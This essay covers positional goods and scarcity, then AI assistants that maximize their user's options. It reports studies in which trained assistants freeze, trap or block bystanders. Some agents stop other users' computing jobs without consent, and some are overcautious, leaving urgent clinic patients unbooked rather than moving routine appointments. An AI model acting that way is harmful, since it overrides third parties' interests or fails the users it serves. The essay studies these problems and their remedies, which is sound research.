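| 30,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| 40,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

Suppose the country gains many high earners while the town builds no new homes, and rent rises from 20,000 to 40,000. A family that earns 50,000 and badly wants to live there has to leave, while a mildly interested family that earns 130,000 can stay. The homes have gone to richer people, who do not always want them more.

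High earners became much more common. NBER's summary of this research, *Why Do House Prices Rise Faster in Some Cities?*, reports that the number of families in metropolitan areas doubled over the period, while the number with incomes above $140,000, in 2000 dollars, grew more than eightfold. The share of high-income families is 43 per cent higher in superstar cities than in average ones, according to figures quoted by the planning website Planetizen.

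In the model, the effect is weaker if builders can easily add homes in the town, or in another place that people like just as much. Prices in the town should then rise little faster than elsewhere. In the example, if enough new homes were built to bring the rent down to 30,000, the keen family could return without forcing the richer one out. Landlords would lose rent, but more families would live where they want to.

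### Do building rules keep cities expensive?

Many economists blame high housing prices in places like San Francisco on a shortage of buildable land and on strict planning rules. If they are right, a rise in demand should mostly raise prices in cities with tight limits and mostly lead to new homes in cities with looser ones.

Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) tested this prediction in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*. They sorted American cities by four standard measures of how hard it is to build, covering terrain, regulation and land's share of home values. They then compared what happened as incomes grew between 2000 and 2020. They found that a 10 per cent rise in prices went with about 10 per cent more homes in both tightly limited and permissive cities. On the usual view, the increase might have been 5 per cent in the tightly limited cities and 20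 per cent in the permissive ones. Prices, rents and population also rose with income to the same extent in both groups.

Critics object that cities where building is easy attract more people, so growth in a city's total income is partly a result of building and not a clean measure of demand. Louie and colleagues reply that if some cities really built more readily than others, prices and the number of homes would still rise together at different rates. They also looked at the shift to remote work after 2019, which raised demand for homes in some cities for reasons largely unrelated to local building. Again, prices and building permits rose about as much in cities where building is tightly limited as in permissive ones.

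This is good evidence that the standard measures do not identify the cities where building responds least to demand, but weaker evidence that building rules do not matter. Louie and colleagues accept that the measures may miss real differences between cities. A comparison between cities also cannot detect a limit that they all share. If every city banned apartment blocks on most of its land, they might all build too little and still respond to demand in the same way.

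The result is also compatible with the existence of superstar cities. Gyourko and colleagues identify these cities by how quickly their prices rose relative to the number of homes, not by a score for land or regulation. But if cities do not differ in how readily they build, something else must explain why some became so much more expensive.

Louie and colleagues doubt that relaxing the rules they measured would produce many more homes. A permit does not guarantee that a home gets built, and a reform that removes one obstacle may change little if others remain. Louie and colleagues do not deny that more homes mean lower prices, and they mention several studies of new buildings, some of which found that rents nearby then rose more slowly. A city that wants lower prices should therefore judge a reform by how many extra homes it produces.

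Building many more homes would not satisfy people's wish for a larger house than their neighbours'. Bellet found that owners in American suburbs value their houses partly by their size relative to others nearby, including houses built after they moved in.

### Can everyone do well in some ranking?

Within any one ranking, nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down. But people can create more rankings. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that envy is wounded self-esteem, and that someone who does badly at basketball or making money can take comfort in doing well at languages. According to a chapter on envy published by Econlib, Nozick thought that if a government made all incomes equal, people would compare themselves on the remaining differences and have fewer chances to find one on which they did well.

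The libertarian writer Will Wilkinson used this to argue against Hirsch and Frank that there is no limit to the number of competitions for status, even if each has only one winner. New technology and new tastes keep adding more. Nobody could be a pop star before radio, and each hobby, church and musical genre has its own ways to excel.

Adding more status rankings can make more people content only if the same people don't come top in all of them. Suppose people are content if they are in the top tenth of at least one ranking. With a single ranking, 10 per cent are content. With ten independent rankings, the share is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. If the same people come top in every ranking, the share stays at 10 per cent.

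It also matters whom people compare themselves with. If each person joins one club and looks only at fellow members, adding more clubs does not change the share of people who are in the top tenth of their club. People gain more when they compare themselves with outsiders. For example, an average amateur pianist may enjoy being the only person in the family who can play.

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2006), in *Class, Flatus, Parties*, objected that some status rankings count for more than others. An office worker whom colleagues despise may be a formidable elf in an online game, but knows that most people think little of the game. World-class footballers get invited to parties, unlike world-class Scrabble players. Wilkinson replied that no such overall order exists, because people disagree about which pursuits count. The star quarterback of a high-school team in a Texas town feels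 on top of the world, and the greater fame of a professional takes nothing away from him.

Farrell conceded in the comments that no single status ranking is recognized by everyone, but maintained that the rankings are connected, and that multiplying them could make everyone happy only if they were unconnected. Another reader noted that fashions change, and said that members of an older generation had searched their family trees for British nobility, while their children looked for transported convicts.

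Wilkinson is persuasive about how people feel. Luttmer's finding that people mostly compare themselves with neighbours of similar education also suggests they do not measure themselves against the whole country. But Wilkinson admits that switching to a different ranking can be extremely difficult. A ranking also needs enough people who care about it. A Go player who commented on Farrell's post said that the United States has about 10,000 active players and that players often complain there are too few of them.

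More damagingly, the philosopher Chris Bertram pointed out in the same discussion that someone outbid by a richer buyer for a house in a beautiful place loses the house, whatever happens to their status. In the model of the superstar town, a family gets a home if its income and taste for the town are high enough, and status in a Scrabble club does not help. The many-rankings argument therefore applies to self-esteem, but not to jobs and homes that go to whoever ranks highest in qualifications or wealth.

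Societies can also make the wealth ranking matter less. *One More Round on Conspicuous Consumption* (Cato Unbound, 2009) argues that a smaller gap between high and low incomes would make it harder for people to stand out by spending. They would still want distinction, but might seek it in more worthwhile ways. Nozick warned about this same effect, which the essay treats as an advantage. Which view is right depends on what people would compete over instead. If they turned to local choirs and amateur science, others might benefit from their efforts, but if they turned to expensive schooling, much of the waste would return.

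### Was Hirsch too gloomy?

Timothy B. Lee argues in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* that people can nearly always opt out of competing for such goods. He says that someone who can't afford Manhattan can live well in Minneapolis, a student who misses Harvard can do fine at Penn State, and nobody needs to own a Rembrandt to be happy.

The Rembrandt example supports Lee's argument. People who want to look at great paintings can visit a museum, buy a print or enjoy a living artist's work, but those who want to own an original have no such substitute. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), puts the value of the *Mona Lisa* at about $900 million, although a print costs very little. But few people are much worse off for not owning an original, so this limit cannot explain widespread frustration with growth.

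Lee's argument works less well for Hirsch's example of leadership jobs. Lee points out that the number of companies is not fixed. If every firm has ten people and one boss, a tenth of workers are bosses. If each firm splits in half, a fifth are. If everyone works alone, all are their own boss but nobody leads anyone. More firms can therefore give many more people independence, but everyone can have a team to lead only if people take turns. Lee also accepts that there can be only 500 chief executives of the 500 largest American firms.

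Manhattan is a difficult case for Lee too. If most people thought Minneapolis was nearly as good as the most expensive cities, the price gap between those cities and the rest should not have doubled in 50 years. Some of the gap may reflect higher pay, but people who move elsewhere give up that pay.

Limits can also tighten. In *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, Donald Hirsch points out that a cap on carbon emissions makes people compete for shares of a fixed total even in their ordinary consumption. Britain was then aiming to cut emissions by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050. Hirsch cites an estimate that emissions would fall by only 37 per cent if everybody in Britain lived at exactly the minimum decent standard. Cleaner technology can relax this limit by letting people consume more for each tonne they emit.

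### What stays scarce when production is cheap?

*Nye on Positional Goods and the Paradox of Growth* (Wilkinson, Cato Unbound, 2009) discusses the economist John Nye's observation that material equality can grow while people feel less equal. When nearly everyone can afford a good car, owning one no longer signals status, so people with money to spare compete for things that remain scarce. Advanced AI could strengthen this effect by making many more goods cheap.

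Trammell's list of things that would remain scarce includes natural beaches, historical artefacts and fast lanes with restricted access. Trammell also uses the term "contest goods" for competitive means such as legal services, marketing and weapons. In a lawsuit, more legal work may make no difference beyond some point because the evidence decides the case, so both sides can stop spending more. In war, by contrast, luck may matter less when both sides have larger forces, so the side that spends more is almost sure to win. Cheap production would then intensify the competition.

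In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects people to spend more on exclusive goods and on goods whose value comes from a human maker. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. In another experiment, bidders valued an artwork more when it was the only copy than when there were many, by 44 per cent if a human had made it and 21 per cent if AI had.

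Not everyone can have the pleasure of owning something exclusive, but that pleasure may be worth much less than the good itself. Suppose 500 people would each value a print at 100 if copies were plentiful, and one of them would value the only copy at 144. Making 500 copies removes the premium of 44 but raises the total value from 144 to 50,000.

Sellers may still prefer to make few copies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a "status games economy" in which manufactured scarcity and proof of human involvement become luxuries. The seller sets the limit on a numbered edition and could drop it at any time, but buyers would then lose the distinction they paid for.

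Trammell doubts that any one scarce good will take a large share of spending for long, because high prices encourage people to invent alternatives. Original Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as other drinks appeared. Prices may not even rise. Using a theoretical model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) finds that automation raises the total rent on a fixed-supply good only if people spend less on automated goods.

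Imas and Trammell disagree mainly about how people will divide their spending, and neither expects AI to create more natural beaches. New alternatives will help only people who are happy to switch to them.

The table sorts some of these goods by what limits them.

| Good | What limits it | What could relax the limit | What would still be scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place in a race | Arithmetic | More races and categories | First place in the race most people watch |
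| Status | Arithmetic, within each ranking | More rankings; less weight on wealth | Top places in rankings that decide who gets jobs and homes |
| A leadership job | Arithmetic: leaders need people to lead | More and smaller organizations; taking turns | The top jobs in the largest organizations |
| A home in a sought-after city | Land and rules, in disputed proportions | More building; other attractive cities | The best sites |
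| A home near the countryside | Geometry, and how densely people build | Denser building; green land kept inside the city | A large garden, nearby fields and a short commute, all at once |
| A quiet beach | Physical: coastline and crowding | Better access to other beaches; limits on daily visitors | The best beach on a sunny weekend |
| An old master painting | Physical: the painter is dead | Museums, copies and new art | Ownership of the original |
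| A place at medical school | Rules and teaching capacity | More funded places and teachers | A place at the most prestigious school |
| A numbered print | The seller's own rule | More copies | The pleasure of owning what others cannot |
| Consumption under a carbon cap | Physical, enforced by a rule | Cleaner technology | Whatever still causes emissions |

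## What happens to other people when an assistant maximizes its own user's reachable outcomes?

An AI assistant that works for one person can widen that person's choices by creating options or by securing scarce ones. Explaining a tax form creates an option without leaving anyone else worse off, but booking the last table at a restaurant means somebody else goes without. An assistant that counts only what its own user can reach has no reason to prefer creating options to securing them.

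### Why not work out what the user wants?

In much of the research on assistance, the assistant tries to infer a user's goal from their behaviour and then help with it. The guess can be wrong because people make mistakes, change their minds, and sometimes want things that the designers left off the list of possible goals.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses a robot that controls four doors to illustrate the problem. A person is heading for door C, but the robot incorrectly predicts B and opens that door instead. A robot that chose doors to give the person more places to go would open both B and C. It would leave the other two shut, because A is too small to get through and D leads to the same place as C.

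This kind of help also leaves the person in charge. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could move them and let the person walk, instead of carrying the person to the other end. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) compares moving the objects to the help of a good parent, who equips a child to make important decisions but does not dictate the outcome.

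### Measuring choice in bits

The measure behind this approach is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, quote their informal description of it as "how much control or influence" an agent has. The formal definition is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

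Here $s$ is the present situation, $A$ is what the person does over the next few steps, and $S'$ is the situation afterwards. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits someone learns about the person's actions by seeing only the result. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, including at random. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel, such as a telephone line. In *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), the channel runs from a person's or robot's actions to what that person or robot later senses.

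If actions make no difference, empowerment is 0 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that perfect control over $N$ different outcomes gives $\log_2 N$ bits. Two outcomes therefore give 1 bit, and four give 2. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. It does not depend on how good those outcomes are, so four rooms that a person dislikes give as many bits as four that the person loves.

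An assistant cannot easily train on this definition, because the maximum includes ways of behaving that nobody has observed. Myers and colleagues instead use "effective empowerment", which drops the maximum and uses people's actual behavior. Someone who faces four open doors has 2 bits of empowerment. Their effective empowerment is also 2 bits if they use all four equally often, but it is 0 if they always take the same door, because an observer would already know the result.

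Myers and colleagues also prove a link between their measure, effective empowerment, and what people want. Suppose a person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, and every state can eventually be reached. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for how well the person does on average. The assumption about goals is strong, since people care about few of the differences between states of the world.

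### From grids to computer code

Du and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated person in the middle of a grid with heavy blocks on all four sides. When an assistant chose between two possible goals and one was correct, the person always reached the correct goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither was correct, the person succeeded only 55 per cent of the time. The assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clue. With an assistant that maximized empowerment, the person always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps.

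Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant sharing the controls. Adding a rough substitute for empowerment to the assistant's training raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. When they gave that term too much weight, the assistant kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land, because a landed craft has few places left to go.

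Myers and colleagues extended the approach to larger problems, including a cooking game in which an assistant passes ingredients to a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant scored 91 when the assistant used this approach, 69 when it acted at random, and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's aims.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write code. They took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point, and had a model estimate how predictable the next stretch of text was. They trained the assistant to suggest the longest stretch that was predictable enough. The assistant fills in routine code and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

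Fourteen of the 18 programmers who tried the assistant preferred it to an untrained one that made short suggestions. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and it interrupted them less often. In tests, a simulated programmer succeeded nearly three times as often with it as with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. All the tasks were competition problems, which differ from everyday programming.

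None of these studies measured the effect on anyone except the user. For code completion this hardly matters, because finishing one programmer's line takes nothing from another. Myers and colleagues warn that designers have to consider whom to empower. They add that somebody could reverse the objective and build an "assistant" that reduces a political opponent's influence.

### Two people and one court

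Nora and Omar each like to play tennis with their own friends in the evening, but there is only one court. Each can turn up or stay at home, and the only outcomes that count are playing and not playing.

If an assistant holds the booking for Nora, she decides whether to play, so she has 1 bit. Omar cannot play, whatever he does, so he has 0 bits.

Now suppose nobody has a booking, both turn up, and a coin toss decides who plays. Nora can still make sure she does not play, but if she turns up, she plays only half the time. We can calculate her empowerment in three steps.

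1. Let $q$ be the probability that Nora turns up. She then plays with probability $q/2$.
2. The uncertainty about whether she plays is $h(q/2)$ bits, where $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. The coin accounts for $q$ bits of it, because one full bit of uncertainty remains whenever she turns up. Her influence is the rest, $h(q/2)-q$.
3. This is largest when $q$ is 2/5, and it then equals $\log_2 1.25$, or about 0.32 bits.

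| Arrangement | Nora | Omar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's assistant always holds the booking | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both turn up and a coin decides | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| They take turns | 1 on her days, 0 on his | 1 on his days, 0 on hers | 1 |

If both want to play every evening, a coin toss gives each of them as many games as taking turns does. Its total is lower because empowerment measures control, and a coin toss takes control away from both. This is somewhat reasonable, since people who know which days are theirs can make plans. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, deliberately build a similar preference into their measure of power, so that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. But the plain total is the same whether the two take turns or one of them has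 a permanent monopoly.

The court has one place each evening, but total empowerment is 0.64 bits or 1 bit depending on how people share it, so Stavrianos's theorem about power in constant-sum games does not apply to empowerment. Each person's empowerment also depends on what they expect of the other. Omar has 0.32 bits if Nora turns up, but 1 bit if she stays at home. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the definition for a single agent does not extend directly to several agents who affect one another.

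The booking gives Nora 1 bit of empowerment whether or not she ever plays. Giving it up would lower her empowerment, so the assistant does better by holding bookings that she may never use. More courts make the problem worse. If playing on different courts counts as different outcomes, one booking gives Nora 1 bit, two give her $\log_2 3$, or 1.58, and eight give her $\log_2 9$, or 3.17, although she can play on only one court at a time. Each extra booking adds less than the one before, but it always adds something, and it may shut out another player.

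Effective empowerment reduces this incentive most when the user's behaviour is predictable. If Nora never plays, the booking gives her no effective empowerment, and the assistant has no reason to hold it. If she plays one evening in ten, unpredictably, it gives her 0.47 bits, so the assistant still gains by keeping a court that stands empty nine evenings in ten. If she plays every evening, her behaviour never varies and the figure is 0 again, even though this is when she would miss the court most.

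Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the gap between empowerment and what a person wants can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to those goals. Counting doing nothing, the person has eight choices at each move, which gives 3 bits per move and 9 bits in total. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal at any move. That allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits in total. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would therefore offer the switches and block the goals.

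### An experiment with a bystander

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how such assistants affect a bystander, a person the assistant does not work for but whom its actions affect. They built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each is a five-by-five grid containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square and score a point on arrival, and their goal then reappears somewhere else. They cannot walk through the boxes, but the assistant can move the boxes. The assistant learns by trial and error and is rewarded only for its effect on the user.

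To define the harm, Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole run, with later moves counting slightly less. Call this sum $J_B$. The bystander's loss is

$$D_B = J_B(\text{reference assistant}) - J_B(\text{trained assistant}).$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is greater than zero. The experiments use an assistant that acts at random as the reference. This separates the effect of what the assistant has learned from the effect of the layout, since a bystander in a cramped corner has few options whoever is helping the user. A comparison with no assistant would be different, because a random assistant sometimes moves a box out of the bystander's way.

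Yang and colleagues also prove that the loss must occur if the trained assistant takes trade-off actions sufficiently more often than the reference assistant does. These actions raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be the difference in how often the two assistants take such actions, added up over the run. Let $\epsilon$ be the most the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. If $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$, the bystander ends up with less empowerment.

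For example, if the trained assistant takes six extra trade-off actions and each takes at least 0.2 bits from the bystander, the bystander loses at least 1.2 bits. If everything else offsets at most 1 bit of that, the net loss is at least 0.2 bits. The theorem is close to simple accounting, since the bystander loses overall whenever the losses exceed the gains. It is still useful because it shows that the harm depends on how often the assistant takes opportunities for harm, not just on whether the layout contains them.

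The main experiment used 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant. Yang and colleagues trained each type either to maximize the user's empowerment or to help the user reach the current goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Serves the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
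| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

A layout counts towards these rates if the bystander does even slightly worse than with a random assistant. If a trained assistant were as likely to help the bystander as to hurt them, the rate would be near 50 per cent. The figures between 43 and 61 per cent are therefore weak evidence that assistants generally harm bystanders, though the 96 per cent is strong evidence that one kind does. The rates do not measure how much control each bystander lost.

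### Knowing the user's goal did not protect the bystander

Bystanders lost empowerment more often when the assistant pursued a single goal than when it tried to widen all its user's options. This was true for every set of abilities tested, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two types of assistant that could move any box.

Yang and colleagues call the goal-serving method "goal inference", but they told this assistant what the user's goal was, so a wrong guess cannot explain the harm. The assistant was serving the correct goal, which did not include what happened to anyone else.

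The researchers explain the 96 per cent by saying that the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal, and freezing the bystander prevented this. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random. If so, the low rate of 27 per cent depends partly on how the researchers calculated empowerment. An assistant that predicted the bystander's movements accurately might also benefit from freezing the bystander.

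Another reason may be that open space on a grid is easy to share. An assistant that maximizes the user's options gains by clearing any part of the grid the user might visit, and the bystander can then walk there too. An assistant pursuing a single goal has no reason to clear anything outside the user's route to it. This would also fit the finding that greater ability did not always mean more harm. When empowerment-maximizing assistants could move any box instead of only those next to them, the rate of harm fell from 56 to 31 per cent.

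An assistant that knows Nora wants to play tennis on Tuesday needs to book the court only for that evening, while one that maximizes her options gains from reserving every evening it can. For goods that people cannot share, an assistant that serves a known goal may well do less harm than one that maximizes options.

### How the bystanders lost control

For each type of assistant, Yang and colleagues examined one layout with especially large losses. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them back pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. It did this when maximizing the user's empowerment, but not when serving the user's goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way, though it did not learn to do this in every training run.

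An assistant that could move any box did not move the one that trapped the bystander in a corner. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so moving the box brought the assistant no reward. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

Scarcity explains only some of these losses. When an assistant stands on somebody's goal or in the only gap, two parties need the same square. But the bystander in the corner stayed trapped because the assistant placed no value on helping, even though freeing them would have harmed the user little or not at all. This counts as a loss only because an assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander.

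### Counting the bystander's options too

The simplest remedy is to train the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues proposed such a sum in 2020 to help agents coordinate. Yang and colleagues tested this remedy in a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts.

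The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander scored more points but the user scored fewer. In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe in more detail, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random. The assistant would also need to know what each bystander can do, which is hard when there are many of them. Somebody also has to decide how much a bystander should count, which is a moral question that experiments can't settle.

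Even with equal weights, the sum can favour a monopoly. In the court example, the sum is 1 bit whether Nora always has the court or takes turns with Omar, so an assistant that maximizes the sum has no reason to make them share. The assistant would also choose the monopoly over the coin toss.

Heitzig and Potham propose a different total, in which people with little power count for more. They measure a person's power $I_h$ in bits, by how reliably the person could attain each of the goals they might have. They then combine everyone's power as

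$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to whoever has least. Suppose four people have 1 bit each and $\xi$ is 2. If one of them loses that bit, no gain to the other three can make up for it.

In the court example, much depends on $\xi$. If playing and not playing are the only possible goals, the setting of $\xi$ Heitzig and Potham favour for reliability gives the same values as before: 1 bit for a person who has the booking, 0 bits for a person who is shut out, and 0.32 bits for each person in a coin toss.

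| $\xi$ | $P$ if Nora always has the court | $P$ if a coin decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.58 | −0.68 |
| 2 | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

With $\xi$ at 1 or 2, the monopoly scores higher than the coin toss even on this measure, because certainty also raises the score. The coin toss scores higher only when the aversion to inequality is stronger. Taking turns scores higher than both at every setting if Nora and Omar would be as happy to play tomorrow as today, since each is then sure of a game. The proposal is so far a theory with small worked cases, and Heitzig and Potham have not yet studied the power people have over one another.

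### Blocked paths are not ranks

The grid experiment leaves out much of what would happen between real people. Its bystanders followed fixed rules, so they could not learn to avoid the assistant, complain to its user or get an assistant of their own. Every layout began with boxes around the user, which gave the assistant plenty to do. The estimate of empowerment covered only the next three moves, was based on everyone moving at random, and counted only where a person ended up. It therefore measured bystanders' freedom of movement more than their ability to get what they wanted.

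The goals in these grids were not rivalrous either. The user and the bystander could have the same goal square, but each scored independently, so one person's arrival did not use up the other's point. Yang and colleagues studied how an assistant can block access to a goal, rather than what happens when only one person can have it.

No study of empowering assistants appears to have tested goods that depend on rank. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list earlier work on assistants that affect several people, including game companions and methods for combining different users' interests, but none of it concerns ranks. A small change to the grid, giving the point only to whoever arrives first, would provide a test. If the assistant then cleared a path that both people could use, but the user was nearer to the goal, the bystander could still reach every square but would lose every race. An estimate of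 empowerment based only on where people can go would show no loss for the bystander.

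## What happens when many people's assistants want the same scarce thing?

The bystanders in the Disempower-Grid study had no assistant of their own. If everyone has one, the assistants may compete for the same job, appointment or stretch of road.

### A contest with assistants

Lena and Tom compete for one prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning is their share of the total effort, as in Tullock's raffle. Lena puts in effort $x$ at a cost of $a$ per unit, and Tom puts in $y$ at a cost of $b$ per unit. An assistant lowers its user's cost per unit.

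1. As in the contest between equal rivals, each adds effort until one more unit gains only what it costs. That gives $y/(x+y)^2=a$ for Lena and $x/(x+y)^2=b$ for Tom.
2. Multiply Lena's equation by $x$ and Tom's by $y$. Both left-hand sides become $xy/(x+y)^2$, so $ax=by$. The two rivals spend the same amount, even if their costs differ.
3. Whoever has the lower cost gets more effort for that money. Lena's chance of winning is therefore $p=b/(a+b)$.
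4. Each spends $xy/(x+y)^2$, which equals $p(1-p)$. After costs, Lena can expect $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, and Tom can expect $(1-p)^2$.

Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, derive the same winning chances as part of a more general model.

Suppose an assistant halves its user's cost, from 1 to ½. If neither rival has one, $p$ is ½ and each can expect 0.25. If only Lena has one, she wins two times in three and can expect 0.44, while Tom can expect 0.11. If both have one, $p$ is ½ and each can again expect 0.25. The table gives Lena's expected gain before she pays for the assistant.

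| | Tom has no assistant | Tom has an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lena has no assistant | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Lena has an assistant | 0.44 | 0.25 |

An assistant is worth 0.19 to Lena if Tom has none and 0.14 if he has one. At any price below about 0.14, each of them does better to buy one whatever the other does. If the price is 0.10, both buy and each ends up with 0.15, although each would have had 0.25 if neither had bought. At a price between 0.14 and 0.19, an assistant is worth buying only if the other person has none, so only one of them buys.

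A more powerful assistant can leave both rivals worse off. If it cuts costs to a tenth, a rival without one can expect to gain less than 0.01 against a rival who has one. Each would then pay up to 0.24 to avoid being the only one without an assistant. A seller who charged that much would take almost everything the two could have gained from the contest, though competition between sellers might keep the price down.

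*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies similar reasoning to junior researchers who want a place on a doctoral programme. In its model, a senior researcher who uses AI to increase a junior colleague's visible output reduces every other applicant's chance of admission.

The argument that assistants would enter this kind of arms race is still mostly theoretical. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and notes that nobody has published such a comparison for Tullock contests. In the games researchers have studied, the models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. If that is also true of contests, assistants might overspend less than the volunteers in laboratory experiments did. But even in equilibrium, Lena and Tom together spend half the value of the prize.

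Lena and Tom waste effort even though each responds as well as possible to the other. Groups of AI agents can also do badly because they don't share information or agree on who should give way. Or they may think alike, so they all crowd into one option and leave another empty.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways of serving users who share a resource. In one, each user has a separate agent on a team. In the other, a single AI agent, called a coordinator, serves all of them. The 77 scenarios were set in four simulated environments. Each request was easy enough for current models, but the users' requests conflicted, so somebody had to compromise.

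In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure usage) but had only 100 million to share. In a second environment, four programmers each wanted a fix added to shared software before a deadline, but had only one or two machines for testing. In a third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and an agent could fit them in only by moving someone's routine appointment.

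The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the agents in a team could message one another. The figures for computing and repairs are the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic figure is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Environment | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
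|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software repairs | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth environment, groups of 4 to 16 people shared a food order or a travel booking, and one person in each group made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met that request about twice as often as the teams did.

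With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Other agents, built on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, often stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

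Runs with such takeovers usually finished work of greater total value than runs of the same scenario without them. When the budget cannot cover every job, stopping a minor job to make room for an important one can raise the total, but the user whose job stops still loses it. The coordinator also had to choose whose jobs to leave out, but it had heard from everyone and worked for all of them. An AI model judged whether the other agent had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

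### What closed the gaps

The remedy depended on what had gone wrong. For the computing budget, adding a team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. With four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator. For software repairs, it was enough to tell agents which repairs mattered most and also tell Sonnet 5 to drop the least important one.

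At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but did not act on it. Opus 5 agents tended to book an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, to use information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Their success rate then rose from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a coordinator without these instructions. Part of the original gap therefore came from each agent's caution about moving other patients, not from a lack of communication.

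For group orders and bookings, putting one agent in charge of the final purchase made almost no difference. The agent that made the purchase had nearly always been sent the special request but often had not read it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46 per cent succeeded with no changes, and 73 per cent succeeded when the purchase was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

These remedies helped the agents make better use of the existing budget and appointments without adding to either, which is possible only where the agents were wasting some of what they had. In a contest for one prize, a team lead could reduce the effort that rivals put in, but there would still be only one prize.

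### Fifty agents and two roads

Agents can also do badly when each is well informed. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads each morning. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everybody uses it, so if the agents split evenly, they all take 60 minutes.

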